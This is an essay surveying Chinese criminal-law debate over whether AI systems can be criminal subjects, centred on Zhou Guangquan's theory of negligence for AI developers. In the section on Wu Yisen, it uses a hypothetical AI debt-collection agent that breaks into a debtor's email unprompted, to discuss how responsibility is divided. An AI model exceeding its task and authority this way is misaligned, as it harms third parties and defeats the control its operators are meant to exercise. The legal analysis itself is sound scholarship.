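# Zhou Guangquan on whether artificial intelligence can bear criminal responsibility

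## Criminal responsibility in Chinese law and the question of AI

Chinese criminal law punishes people and, for certain offences, organisations. Since about 2017, Chinese criminal lawyers have debated whether a court could one day convict an artificial intelligence (AI) system itself, and not only somebody who built or used it. Zhou Guangquan (周光权), a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, looks for responsibility among the humans involved. Zhou's article on negligence in the age of AI, *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026), starts from the premise that AI technology cannot operate without people. Zhou therefore treats the legal problem as a "human-machine hybrid" and argues that the core of negligence is whether those who design programs and make products can control the risks.

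Zhou holds the Tan Zhao Chair at Tsinghua and studied law at Renmin University of China. Tsinghua University Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020), a profile since updated, lists him as dean from July 2022 to June 2025. In March 2024, Tsinghua University's *聚焦2024全国两会* (2024), a news page on that year's legislative session, listed him as a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. NPC Observer's *FAQs* describe that committee's role in the legislative process as unique among the NPC's special committees. The university's page for the following year, *聚焦2025全国两会* (2025), called him an NPC deputy and a "veteran" of legislation. His article *法典化时代的刑法典修订* calls for a full revision of the Criminal Law, including new minor offences, provided that the law stays restrained in what it protects.

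### What the Criminal Law requires

A criminal subject (犯罪主体) is a person or organisation that the law treats as able to commit a crime and bear punishment for it. China's Criminal Law, which took its present form in 1997 and has been amended many times since, recognises two kinds: natural persons, and "units" such as companies. Article 3 permits punishment only where a statute provides for it. An AI system is neither a person nor a unit, so no Chinese court can convict one today, and punishing one would require new legislation. Supporters of punishing AI accept this. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, the Japanese translation of a 2019 article, Liu Xianquan (2021), who teaches at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, defends the punishment of future AI systems as a proposal about what the law should become.

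For a natural person, the inquiry begins with conduct. The person must have done something, or failed to do something the law required, and thoughts alone are not enough. The inquiry then turns to the person's state of mind. Under Article 14, a person acts intentionally if they know that their act will have a result harmful to society and either want that result or let it happen. Under Article 15, a person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harmful result but carelessly did not, or if they foresaw it but rashly trusted that it would not happen. Negligence is a crime only where a specific provision makes it one.

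Liu Renwen gives a medical example in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, an article on the criminal risks of intelligent agents. An AI surgeon makes a mechanical error while replacing a patient's hip. The human doctor, who should have been supervising, does not notice in time to take over, and the patient has to have the operation again. Liu would hold the doctor responsible for negligence, because proper supervision would have kept the machine's fault from causing harm.

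Under Article 16, an act that causes harm is not a crime if the harm results from neither intent nor negligence, but from forces that nobody could resist or causes that nobody could foresee. Liu Xianquan applies the same rule to AI. If the harm comes from the limits of current technology and from causes that were hard to foresee, it is an accident, and neither developer nor user bears criminal responsibility. This rule creates what lawyers call the responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and existing rules allow no human to be blamed. Liu Renwen describes a case in which diligent people build a system that meets every reasonable product standard, but the system goes on learning and injures someone in a way they could not have predicted. Punishing them would breach the principle that people answer only for what they can be blamed for. Such gaps are not peculiar to AI. Article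 16 gives the same result when a bridge collapses for reasons no engineer could have known, and few people see that as a reason to hold the bridge itself criminally responsible.

Under Article 17, people bear full criminal responsibility from the age of sixteen. Those aged fourteen or fifteen are responsible only for certain grave crimes, including intentional killing, rape and robbery. Amendment XI, which Zhang Xiaoning's *中国の刑事立法に関する最新の動向* dates to 1 March 2021, extended responsibility to children aged twelve or thirteen. They can be prosecuted only for intentional killing, or for intentional injury that causes death or, through especially cruel means, severe disability. The circumstances must also be vile, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body, must approve the prosecution. Children under twelve bear no criminal responsibility. Article 18 exempts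 people whose mental illness left them unable to recognise or control what they were doing, once a legal procedure has confirmed this. If the illness only weakened that ability, they remain responsible, but the court may reduce the sentence.

Both articles rest on the idea of capacity for criminal responsibility, which is the ability to understand what one is doing and to control it. Chinese lawyers call these abilities "recognition" and "control", and both terms recur throughout the argument about AI.

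Under Article 30, companies and other organisations can be held responsible for unit crimes (单位犯罪), but only for offences where the law provides for it. Usually the court fines the unit and also punishes the people directly responsible. The Criminal Law of 1979 did not cover units. Liu Xianquan gives as one important reason that none of that law's principal punishments, which ran from supervision in the community to death, could apply directly to an organisation. The legislature later solved this by making both the unit and its people punishable.

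A unit still depends on human beings for everything it does. Under Liu Renwen's conditions, other branches of law must already recognise the organisation, its decision-making body must have formed the will to commit the offence, its members must carry out the decision, and the proceeds must go to the organisation. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), adds that the shareholders in effect bear the fine, which gives them a reason to improve how the company is run.

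### Weak and strong AI

Liu Xianquan sorts machines into three groups. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines, have no capacity for deep learning, the technique by which layered networks learn from data. Weak AI has this capacity but acts within the design and programming humans gave it. Strong AI, which does not exist, would form its own will and act on it outside its programming.

Liu classes AI as strong or weak by whether it has a will of its own, regardless of its skill. Liu therefore counts as weak the Go programs that beat the world's champions and "Alpha Doctor", a Chinese system for reading medical images. In August 2017, Alpha Doctor competed against doctors from a top-grade hospital at spotting rectal cancer in scans, and it was slightly more accurate than they were and far faster. Norman, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained on images and text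 about death until it gave morbid descriptions, is still weak in Liu's sense because its output depended on the data and program that its makers supplied.

Liu's legal argument depends on strong AI differing in kind from other machines, but Liu weakens this distinction by also estimating how much of each machine is "human": 10 to 30 per cent for a cash machine, perhaps 50 to 70 per cent for weak AI, and 90 per cent or more for strong AI. These figures make strong AI look like the top of a scale of ability, and Liu offers no way of measuring them.

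Other writers distinguish weak from strong AI differently. Ye describes weak AI as a specialised problem-solver without consciousness or will, and strong AI as a system that can do everything humans do, is aware of itself and its surroundings, and adjusts its tasks accordingly. This definition of strong AI requires both broad ability and consciousness. A system with very broad abilities but no will of its own would meet only the first requirement, whereas under Liu's definition it would clearly be weak.

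The choice of definition matters because Liu also describes strong AI as having independent powers of recognition and control, the abilities that make up capacity for criminal responsibility. Anyone who accepts that a system is strong in this sense therefore accepts that it has this capacity. Two questions remain open: whether such a system can exist, which Ye denies, and whether capacity is enough to make something a criminal subject, which Liu Renwen denies.

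There is hardly any dispute about weak AI. Ye observes that both camps treat it as a tool and hold its developers or users responsible. Ye also complains that opponents of AI responsibility often answer claims about strong AI with facts about weak AI, which do not address those claims.

### The debate after July 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made AI a matter of national strategy and set goals in three steps. In a passage that Liu Xianquan quotes, the plan also called for laws, ethical norms and policies on AI and for the ability to assess and supervise its safety. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, dated the explosive growth of criminal lawyers' writing on AI to 2017 and suggested that the plan's policy signal may have contributed to it. Liu Renwen disagrees with Liu Yanhong about the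 value of this research but gives the same account of how it began.

Liu Yanhong thought much of the work worthless because authors were attaching "AI" to any legal topic, inventing false problems and abandoning the methods of legal doctrine, a trend the article calls "anti-intellectual". Liu Renwen replied that the risks were real and pointed to incidents. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany seized a technician and pressed him against a metal plate, killing him. In China the same year, a platform obtained personal information illegally by using AI to defeat the image tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. A Tesla on automated driving was in a fatal crash in 2016, and an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. These cases show that AI can be involved in serious harm, but they all concern weak AI, so they do not support punishing a machine,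 which Liu Renwen also opposes.

In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, an article on corporate compliance and AI, Yu Chong objected that colleagues were writing "science-fiction criminal law" and neglecting data security and the regulation of algorithms, but the discussion has continued. The law journal *法学家* published Zhou's article in July 2026. Eight months earlier, it had published a new attempt to give AI a place in criminal law without making it responsible.

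### Acting, deserving blame and being worth punishing

Yu notes that the literature approaches AI through the criminal subject, responsibility and punishment. In *人工智能刑事责任主体否定*, Lu Yu and Deng Wendi (2020) similarly divide their case against AI responsibility into qualification, act and punishment. It helps to separate three questions, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others: whether an AI system can act in the sense that matters to criminal law, whether anyone can properly blame it, and whether punishing it would serve a purpose.

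The law already separates acting from deserving blame. If a ten-year-old stabs a classmate, the act can be wrongful under criminal law, but Article 17 rules out responsibility. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, the earlier article in *法学家*, makes a comparable separation for AI. Wu proposes that some systems could be act-subjects (行为主体), whose conduct can be assessed under criminal law although they cannot themselves bear responsibility. The proposal relies on the social theory of action, which concerns what conduct means in society. In Wu's version, an AI system's behaviour would count as an act if the system had autonomous awareness at the time and the behaviour was equivalent in social significance to a human act.

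The practical benefit would be that courts could draw on existing doctrines about several participants in one crime, for instance where one participant goes beyond the common plan or where a supervisor is negligent. Yu takes the opposite view, that criminal law should assess the developer's conduct and never the AI system's own "behaviour". Wu's condition of autonomous awareness is also demanding. If it means anything like human awareness, present-day systems may not meet it, and the category would be nearly as hypothetical as strong AI.

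Blame depends on recognition and control, and Ye treats the two separately. Ye accepts that AI may one day match or exceed humans at recognition, but argues that its control will always be zero, because it cannot have consciousness and therefore cannot have free will. Ye's example is a driverless car, which does not move until a human starts it. The example is weak, because a human starting the car does not show who or what chose each manoeuvre along the way.

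Liu Renwen's objection does not depend on predictions about technology. Animals also recognise things and control their movements, but nobody prosecutes them. The law requires an understanding of norms, meaning the ability to grasp that an act is forbidden and to hold back for that reason. This capacity is necessary but not sufficient for being a criminal subject. Under Article 17, for example, an eleven-year-old who knows that killing is wrong still bears no criminal responsibility.

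Ye argues that punishing a machine would not serve the purpose of deterrence. Ye cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that the threat of punishment works by outweighing the pleasure a person expects from a crime. A machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain cannot make this comparison, so the threat of deleting its data would not deter it. Liu Renwen quotes the scholar Shi Fang as saying that punishing a machine would not console its victims at present either.

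Neither argument addresses the simpler aim of stopping a dangerous system from doing further harm. Deleting or rewriting its program might achieve that very well. Liu Renwen asks why, if rewriting works, the designers did not write the program that way originally, and concludes that the law can remove the danger without any finding of guilt. Where there is evidence that a system has seriously harmed people and will continue to do so, the judicial authorities could hear technical experts and then order measures to make it safe. Such an order would be based only on future danger, as with other hazardous objects, and would require neither capacity nor blame.

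## Can an AI system be a criminal subject? Zhou Guangquan and Liu Xianquan

### How far Zhou's premise reaches

Zhou introduces a theory of negligence with the premise that AI cannot operate without people. The abstract of the 2026 article does not mention strong AI or discuss whether a machine could be a criminal subject, so readers can only infer any view Zhou holds on those questions from this premise.

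The premise fits the cases that Chinese courts now hear. In *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生*, a report for Legal Daily, Chen Lei (2026) describes a fraud from April 2025. A man in Huangshi, Hubei, visited elderly people who lived alone and put them on the phone to accomplices, who used AI to imitate the voices of the victims' grandsons. Three people handed over 60,000 yuan in cash. The court sentenced the man to two years and one month in prison and did not need to consider whether the voice program was criminally responsible. The legal scholars Chen interviewed saw no need at present for major changes to the Criminal Law or to the basic positions of its theory.

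But human involvement alone does not rule out the machine's criminal responsibility. Two people who rob a shop can both be guilty, and a unit crime can have both a corporate and a human offender. If people are always involved, a court will always have some human conduct to examine, but the machine could still be a second offender. Liu Xianquan proposes that if a strong AI committed a crime together with its developer or user, they would share responsibility under the ordinary rules on joint crime.

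Zhou also refers to the application of a technology, which suggests something people use. A strong AI that had escaped human control would no longer be in use in that sense. Zhou could reply that no such system can exist, or that its makers would still be responsible for creating it. The second reply is closer to the abstract, which emphasizes controlling risk. It would let prosecutors charge a human but leave open whether they should charge the machine too.

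### Liu's argument: from tool to offender

Liu Xianquan argued in 2019 that as machines' capacities for recognition and control grow, human will plays a smaller part in their conduct. The user of an ordinary robot decides what it does. With weak AI, the developer's program also shapes the outcome, so Liu would place duties on developers as well as users. A strong AI would decide for itself. Liu argues that free will is the core of capacity for criminal responsibility, so responsibility must shift to the person or machine whose will is behind the act.

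Even the first stage has consequences for existing law. Liu regards a cash machine as partly human because it checks cards and passwords, as bank clerks used to do. He concludes that using someone else's card deceives the machine and is therefore fraud. Exploiting a mechanical fault is different because it deceives nobody. Liu compares it to taking money from a person with a mental illness, which is theft. An example is the case of Xu Ting, who withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine in 2006 when he had only about 170 yuan in the bank.

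Liu Yanhong objects to extending the term AI in this way. China has had cash machines since 1987, and the legal debate over whether a machine can be deceived did not depend on AI. A cash machine repeats a process automatically, whereas autonomy involves choice. Liu Xianquan (2026) has since extended the term further, calling cash machines "ordinary AI robots" in *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响*, an article on AI and property crime. The example also gives little support to the next step of the argument. A machine that stands in for a clerk can perhaps be deceived as a clerk can, but it does not follow that the machine could be guilty of a crime.

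The test for guilt is whether a machine acts on its own will outside its program. Ye Liangfang quotes a 2018 version in which Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia would hold a machine responsible if it developed a will through deep learning and then did serious harm outside the scope of its program. The meaning of "outside" is unclear. Systems that learn from data often do things their makers did not foresee, such as playing a surprising move at Go, but these actions are still products of the program and its training. Liu classes such systems as weak. A court would therefore need evidence of a will beyond unpredictable behavior, and Liu does not say what that evidence would be. Wu Yisen similarly objects that the theory gives no way to determine when it starts to apply.

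Liu says more about recognition. A strong AI would perceive events through electronic eyes and ears, and judge its conduct by ethical and legal norms written into its program. This seems to conflict with the requirement that the machine's crimes lie outside its program. Liu replies that humans are not born with ethics either but learn it from others, and that writing norms into a machine is equivalent to teaching them. This reply is reasonable as long as the machine, like a human, can choose whether to follow what it has learned.

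### Cognition, consciousness and emotion

Ye denies that a machine could ever make such a choice. Ye thinks many opponents of AI responsibility concede too much by saying only that machines are not advanced enough yet. Ye's own case has three parts.

The first concerns cognition. Ye wrote in 2019 that AI was capable only in single domains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, searched through huge numbers of moves, and the Go program AlphaGo relied on records of human games and very fast computation. Neither had common sense. A three-year-old knows that picking up a toy block changes its position but not its colour or shape, whereas a programmer would have to list everything that stays the same, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ye thought that general AI was possible in theory but harder than climbing Everest, and that machines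 had no way to arrive at new knowledge.

General-purpose models have made this part of the case out of date. A single model now writes software, interprets images, answers legal questions and proves new theorems, without having been given a list of facts about toy blocks. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定*, argues from cognitive science that AI merely simulates the lower levels of human cognition. Zhen is right that criminal lawyers risk circular reasoning if they try to settle the matter with their own concepts, since Liu's definition of strong AI already includes the capacity in dispute. But a model that simulates cognition still performs these tasks. Calling it a simulation counts against it only if real understanding also requires consciousness, which is Ye's second ground.

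Ye considers three ways engineers might produce consciousness. They could copy a brain, but scientists know too little about how brains work. They could give a machine something like a child's curiosity, but Ye thinks the result would still be calculation. Or they could connect a brain to a computer, but in the connections Ye describes, the human gives commands and the machine only reacts. Ye argues that even a full explanation of consciousness would not help, because machines are made of silicon and human consciousness forms as a person grows up.

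Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, take the opposite view of what is possible in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. Different materials can therefore produce the same state, just as a clock can run on springs or a battery. If they are right, being made of silicon does not prevent a system from being conscious. But neither functionalism nor the progress of general-purpose models shows that any existing system is conscious, because people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is aware of doing it.

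Ye also accuses believers in strong AI of contradicting themselves, because they say both that machines will act freely and that humans can always switch them off. This objection is weak because someone can have a will even when others can stop them from acting on it, as a prisoner does when a guard stops him from leaving.

The third ground is emotion. Affective computing systems detect people's feelings and display feelings in response. Ye regards the feelings they display as the output of a calculation, which supports Ye's argument that punishment could not deter a machine. But Ye takes the idea of freedom from Immanuel Kant, for whom a choice is free when sensory impulses do not determine it. A lack of feelings would not make a machine unfree in that sense, so Ye still needs the argument about consciousness to show that a machine could not deserve blame.

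### Liu's later view of generative AI

Liu Xianquan's own later work also uses Kant's terms, but to support the opposite conclusion. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (Liu 2024) discusses generative AI, which produces text or images, with ChatGPT as the main example. Liu still classes it as weak AI, but rejects four reasons for ruling it out as a criminal subject: that it is not human, that it is not alive, that it has no human brain, and that existing penalties do not suit it. Liu suggests that such systems, like humans, may be subject both to the laws of nature and to moral law, which a free being gives to itself. On that basis, Liu presumes that they may have free will and so may meet the most essential condition of responsibility.

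The four replies remove reasons for excluding AI systems but don't give a reason to include them. The last step has to supply one, and it moves from the possibility that a system is subject to moral law to a presumption that it may be free. A system that had adopted a moral rule for itself could give exactly the same answers as one trained to follow the rule, so we cannot tell from the answers which kind a system is. The presumption also fits badly with the 2019 categories, in which weak AI has no will of its own. If ChatGPT may have free will, Liu needs to explain why it still counts as weak.

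By August 2026 Liu was describing the present as a transition between the two eras. Liu writes that in the strong era the law should gradually recognise AI as having both rights and responsibilities. The article on property crime relies on the theory, which Liu traces to the philosopher John Locke, that labour is the source of property. On this view, generative AI can already create property through its labour, although it lacks the legal status to own any.

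### The comparison with companies

Liu argues for changing the law by comparing strong AI with companies, which the legislature has already made criminal subjects through unit crime. A company exists only through its members, whereas a strong AI would be an individual with its own will, and in that respect more like a human being. Liu reasons that the legislature therefore has no ground for excluding strong AI.

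Liu Yanhong draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. A company cannot form a will separate from its leaders' will, whereas a strong AI is supposed to form its will outside human control, so the company is no precedent for treating a strong AI as a criminal subject. A fine on a company works through its shareholders, as Ye argues, but a strong AI's crime would have nobody behind it for the penalty to influence in this way.

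Deleting a valuable system might hurt its owner, much as a fine hurts shareholders. But the penalty would again work through humans, and a court that found the owner at fault could punish the owner directly.

The comparison does help Liu answer one objection. Some critics argued that an AI system could not be a criminal subject because no Chinese penalty, from death to confiscation of property, could apply to it. Liu replies that legislators decide first what is a crime and then how to punish it, as they did with companies. This shows that a lack of suitable penalties is not a permanent obstacle, but it gives no reason to think that a machine deserves punishment.

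In support, Liu Xianquan also cites a 2016 European Parliament proposal to give the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", and Saudi Arabia's decision in 2017 to grant citizenship to a robot called Sophia. The passage Liu quotes from the proposal is about paying for damage, a matter of civil law. Liu Yanhong dismisses Sophia as a publicity stunt in a country where, at the time, women did not have the right to drive on their own. Liu Xianquan concedes that neither Sophia nor the robots in the proposal come anywhere near strong AI.

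Supporters of AI responsibility have an older precedent in animal trials. Historians have counted more than two hundred in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. In 1522 a church court at Autun, in France, tried a group of rats for destroying crops. Ye replies that the animals could not connect the trial with what they had done, so it could not deter them or any other animal from doing the same.

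### The penalties Liu proposes

For a strong AI that exists only as software, Liu proposes three penalties, which a court would choose according to the harm:

- Deleting data would remove the information that the system needed for its crime. Liu compares this to cutting off a murderer's hands.
- Modifying the program would limit its learning and its access to data, until it could act only within human control.
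- Deleting the program would correspond to the death penalty.

A robot with a body could also lose some or all of its freedom of movement. During that time, people would re-educate it by loading ethical and legal norms into it again. They would destroy robots that did not respond. Fines would become possible if the law allowed machines to own property, and Liu's later argument about labour is a step towards that.

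Liu Yanhong points out that repair shops already delete data, replace programs and scrap devices without anyone convicting the device first, and that the only question is whether the repair works. Punishment is supposed to condemn an offender and to hurt, but a machine has no sense of touch and feels less than an ant. Liu Xianquan says advances in biology and neuroscience may give future machines feelings and a sense of touch, and that existing human punishments might then suit them. This reply depends on future technology and on Ye being wrong about emotion.

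Liu says that modifying the program would take away the machine's independent recognition and control, turning a strong AI into a weak one. The machine would then have no choice about obeying the law, unlike a reformed human offender, who can still break it but chooses not to. Re-educating robots is closer to what prisons try to do, but it is unclear why a robot must stay locked up if technicians can load the norms quickly.

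### Whether to legislate in advance

More broadly, Liu Yanhong complains that lawyers are writing rules for a defendant who does not exist. Liu Yanhong remarks that even the greatest emperors of ancient China would not have drafted a law against drunk drivers, and that if lawyers must prepare for strong AI just in case, they might as well prepare for aliens. If machines do become more intelligent than humans and independent of them, they may have no interest in laws humans wrote for them.

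Liu Xianquan has two replies. The first is that preparing for strong AI is safer than not preparing. If lawyers prepare and it never comes, they will have worried for nothing, but if they do not prepare and it does come, humanity may be helpless. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI might end human civilisation, while Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that it could not threaten human safety. Liu trusts Hawking over Li, who has a commercial reason to avoid regulation. The second reply is that making criminal law is slow, and by the time strong AI exists it may be too late to control it.

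The wager is a good argument for safety measures but a much weaker one for criminal trials. People can disarm a dangerous machine without convicting it, and once they can no longer disarm it, a conviction will not protect anybody. Preparing such a law may also do more harm than Liu assumes, because a developer could use it to shift blame to the machine. Liu's rule on joint crime would limit this, but only where prosecutors could prove the developer's involvement.

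Zhou and Liu Yanhong reach similar positions by different methods. Liu Yanhong wants scholars to work from the system of legal doctrine, and blames the talk of AI offenders on a habit of solving isolated problems. Zhou writes that in negligence, thinking about problems matters more than thinking about systems. But Liu Yanhong identifies the effect of technology on people's own duties of care as a real question for lawyers, and Zhou's article addresses that question.

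### Wu Yisen's middle position

Wu thinks the view that AI is simply a tool cannot fully account for its autonomy, and looks for a position between that view and Liu's theory. Suppose a firm sets an AI agent to collect overdue debts and the agent, without being told to, breaks into a debtor's email account. On the tool view, the court looks only at what the firm and the developer did. Liu would reach the same result unless the agent had a will of its own. Wu would let the court assess the break-in as the agent's own act, if the agent met the conditions for an act-subject, and then work out the responsibility of each human involved. Unless legislation makes AI a criminal subject, the people behind it would bear what Wu calls vicarious responsibility (替代责任), or responsibility for what another has done.

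Chang Li-ching, a criminal law scholar in Taiwan, rejects the first step, arguing in *人工知能時代における刑法への挑戦と対応* that a self-driving car has no legal personality and that its behaviour therefore has no meaning in criminal law. Wu would answer that Chinese law leaves room for actors other than natural persons.

Zhou's abstract leaves this dispute open, because a "human-machine hybrid" problem could include acts by the machine or consist only of human acts carried out through it. Zhou would have to agree with Wu that, under present law, responsibility falls on humans. Both also use the principle of trust, the rule that people may normally rely on others to do their part properly.

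Vicarious responsibility would be harder for Zhou to accept. Under Zhou's theory, responsibility depends on whether the accused could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and punishment must have limits. If Wu means that people should answer for an AI system's act even when they are not at fault, Zhou would have to disagree. If Wu still requires fault, the two differ mainly in how they describe the case.

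They could also disagree about the debt collector. When one participant in a crime goes beyond the common plan, the others are normally not responsible for the excess. Applying this rule to the agent might clear the firm and the developer of the break-in. Zhou's approach could not clear them so quickly, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may be the very danger its designers had a duty to foresee and control.

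## Zhou's theory of negligence for those who design and make AI

When an AI system causes harm that its makers did not intend, a court can usually convict them only if they were negligent. Chinese criminal lawyers disagree about whether negligence means failing to foresee a harm or failing to avoid it.

Suppose a factory owner stores solvent beside a heater and a fire kills a worker. The owner is at fault for not foreseeing the fire under the old theory of negligence, and for not moving the solvent under the new one. The owner would be convicted under either theory, but the results can differ when someone foresees a danger and takes every precaution the law expects, and the harm happens anyway. Such a person is not guilty under the new theory, as Yang Xufeng (2023) explains in *过失犯的结果回避可能性*, an article on whether a harm was avoidable. This matters for road traffic, where everybody can foresee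 that some people will die. Liu Yanhong (2010) therefore argues in *注意规范保护目的与交通过失犯的成立* that the duty to avoid the result is the essence of negligent traffic offences, with foreseeability as its precondition.

The two theories have since become more alike. Yang notes that defenders of a revised old theory now also consider how dangerous the conduct was, and that some accept a separate duty to avoid the result.

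Lawyers also disagree about how definite the foresight must be. Most require specific foresight, meaning that the accused could have foreseen the result and the essential part of how it would come about. A minority think a vague unease that something may go wrong is enough. In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, an article on crashes by self-driving cars, Wei Chao (2024) points out that the majority often apply their own standard loosely. The Japanese scholar Nishida Noriyuki rejects unease as too abstract. But in a case where a guest smoking in bed started a hotel fire that killed 32 people, Nishida required the hotel's representative to foresee only what a fire would do in a building without sprinklers, not how it would start.

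In the abstract of the 2026 article, Zhou writes that a sound theory should move beyond the rival schools and focus on whether the result could have been avoided. The new theory already took that position, and Wei cites Zhou's 2021 textbook in support of it. Zhou therefore seems to settle the first dispute largely in favour of the new theory. His answer to the second dispute is more original.

### Whether care would have made a difference

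The abstract does not set out a test of avoidability, but Zhou (2005) proposed one in *结果假定发生与过失犯*, an article about harms that might have happened even if the accused had been careful. In one of his cases, a van driver exhausted after a night of mahjong stops suddenly on a motorway to sleep. A lorry travelling at 130 kilometres an hour hits the van and kills all four people inside. They would very probably have died even if the lorry had been travelling at 100, which was within the speed limit.

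Zhou accepts that the lorry driver caused the deaths. The driver's negligence depends on whether speeding clearly increased the danger, which a court should judge using everything known after the event. Here it did not, so Zhou would acquit.

In another case, a surgeon leaves to take a long-distance call, delaying an operation on a cancer patient, who dies. Nobody can be sure whether prompt surgery would have saved the patient. Zhou reports that German courts would acquit because of this doubt, whereas Italian scholars would acquit only if the patient was certain to die anyway. He prefers the Italian approach. In his view, if a breach of duty clearly increased the danger, doubt about whether proper care would have saved the patient does not excuse it. If it is unclear whether the breach increased the danger at all, he would acquit under Article 16.

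A third case, closer to product design, concerns a brush factory owner who gives workers goat hair without disinfecting it as the rules require. Four of them die of anthrax, but the prescribed disinfectant would not have killed the bacteria. Zhou would not convict the owner of negligence. If he applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer who skipped a compulsory safety test would not be guilty of negligently causing a death that the test could not have helped prevent.

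### Foreseeing a danger without knowing its form

Zhou keeps foreseeability as a precondition of the duty to avoid the result, but lowers the standard for AI. He requires "low-degree" foresight of a danger, which is less certain than specific foresight and hard to link to a particular event. The developer need not be able to foresee a fairly specific course of events, but mere unease is not enough. Zhou aims to balance encouraging innovation against preventing major accidents.

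The abstract does not give the reason for a middle standard, but it is easy to see. Developers of a system that learns from data can seldom predict its particular mistakes, so requiring specific foresight would clear nearly all of them. A standard that required only unease would exclude hardly anyone, since every developer knows that AI can go wrong.

Yang argues that the law can rely on weak foresight without demanding too much of people if it requires only lighter precautions against less foreseeable harm. In a case from Changsha, a removal driver left the agreed route for a dark, deserted road and quarrelled with a passenger who was not wearing a seat belt. The passenger leaned out of the window, fell and died, and the court convicted the driver of negligently causing death. Yang agrees with the verdict because a fall was possible, though unlikely, once the passenger left their seat beside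 an open window, and the driver could easily have told them to sit down or closed the window. In another case, a woman jumped from a moving car after arguing with her husband about whether to eat hotpot or visit their daughter. Yang thinks the court was wrong to convict the husband, because nobody would have expected her to jump.

On this approach, an AI developer who receives a faint warning might have to run more tests or restrict how customers use a product, but would not have to abandon it. This would suit Zhou's aim, although the abstract does not propose matching precautions to the strength of the warning.

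### The duties to gather information and build in risk exclusion

Zhou describes two duties. The first is to gather information about risks. The second, which rests on the first, is the duty to build in risk exclusion (风险排除预设义务). It requires those who design programs or make products to prepare a plan for controlling the risks, one that is reasonable and systematic under the technical conditions of the time. Zhou treats this second duty as the core of the duty to avoid the harmful result.

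The abstract gives no examples. For a car maker, the first duty might mean studying test records and reports of similar accidents. The second might mean adding a backup sensor, limiting the speed in fog and preparing a way to withdraw faulty software. Because the duty applies at the design stage, the negligent act may occur months or years before anyone is hurt.

Li Hong and Yang Xuanyu, two of Zhou's colleagues at Tsinghua, had already criticised the idea of a duty to gather information, as it appears in a Japanese theory of foreseeability. In *过失犯中结果预见可能性的认定* (2024), they propose that a court start from the danger signals that existed at the time. The court would then ask whether the accused was aware, or as good as aware, of those signals, and whether the signals would easily have brought to mind the essential course of the accident. This gives developers a clearer idea of what the law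 expects, but a company that kept no test records might have few signals to notice. Zhou's duty removes the advantage of keeping no records, but it requires courts to decide how much searching was enough.

### Three limits on punishment

Zhou's limits on punishment are permitted risk, the principle of trust and the restraint of criminal law.

A permitted risk is one that the law tolerates because the activity is useful and people have taken proper precautions. Zhou discusses it after the duties, as a limit on punishment. Li Yu (2024), in *容许风险与自动驾驶场景中的注意义务*, objects to treating it as a restriction added at the end. For Li, permitted risk distributes risks among developers, makers, users and others, and so determines what each must do. Zhou's order also makes it unclear what permitted risk adds, since a maker who has built in reasonable controls has already met the duty to avoid the result.

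Overall usefulness also does not justify every distribution of risk. Wei cites research in which the vision systems of automated cars were 5 per cent worse at detecting people with darker skin than people with lighter skin. Even if a maker had done its best to remove the difference, Wei would not call the remaining risk permitted, since the law would then protect some people less because of their skin colour.

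Under the principle of trust, a car maker may normally rely on its camera supplier to have tested the cameras properly. This reliance must be reasonable, so if the maker's own tests show that the cameras fail in rain, it can no longer assume that they work. *过失犯的行为不法与注意义务的功能分析* (2024), an article on the function of duties of care, treats the principle as a rule for dividing duties among people rather than a test of what they could foresee. Yang Ning (2025), in *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任*, discusses the newer question of whether a safety operator may rely on the driving system itself.

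Under the principle of restraint in criminal law, punishment is a last resort. The Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its opinions on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026. According to *开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, a report by Sun Mantao (2026) for Guangming Online, the head of the court's research office said that courts must severely punish deliberate crimes committed with AI but be cautious in handling innovative conduct in AI research and use.

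### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a driver-assistance system over 2 million kilometres and records 12 near misses. Each time, the system brakes late for a stationary vehicle. The company puts the system on sale. Later, a car using it hits a fallen tree and a passenger dies.

If the court requires specific foresight, whether the company could foresee the accident depends on how the court describes it. The company had no reason to expect a collision with a fallen tree in particular, but it had 12 warnings about stationary objects. Wei would choose the broader description. In a similar case, Wei sets aside details such as the place and the victim's identity and asks whether the maker could foresee that the system might fail to tell a pedestrian from the surroundings.

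If unease is enough for foreseeability, the company could have foreseen the accident even without a near miss. The court would still have to decide whether the company had taken proper precautions.

This case would probably meet Zhou's standard too, though this is an inference from the abstract. The company could not know what a car would hit, but it could foresee that the system might not brake for something standing still. The answer would be less clear if all 12 near misses had come from a steering fault, because they would then have given little warning of this accident.

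Now suppose nobody at the company studied the records. If the engineers had looked, they would have found that the software was classifying stationary objects as false alarms, and could have corrected it in time. Those responsible would then have breached both of Zhou's duties, and the death would have been avoidable. But if no sensor available at the time could have detected the tree, under the 2005 test they would not be held to have caused the death, however careless they had been. If experts could not agree, the court would ask whether ignoring the records had clearly increased the danger.

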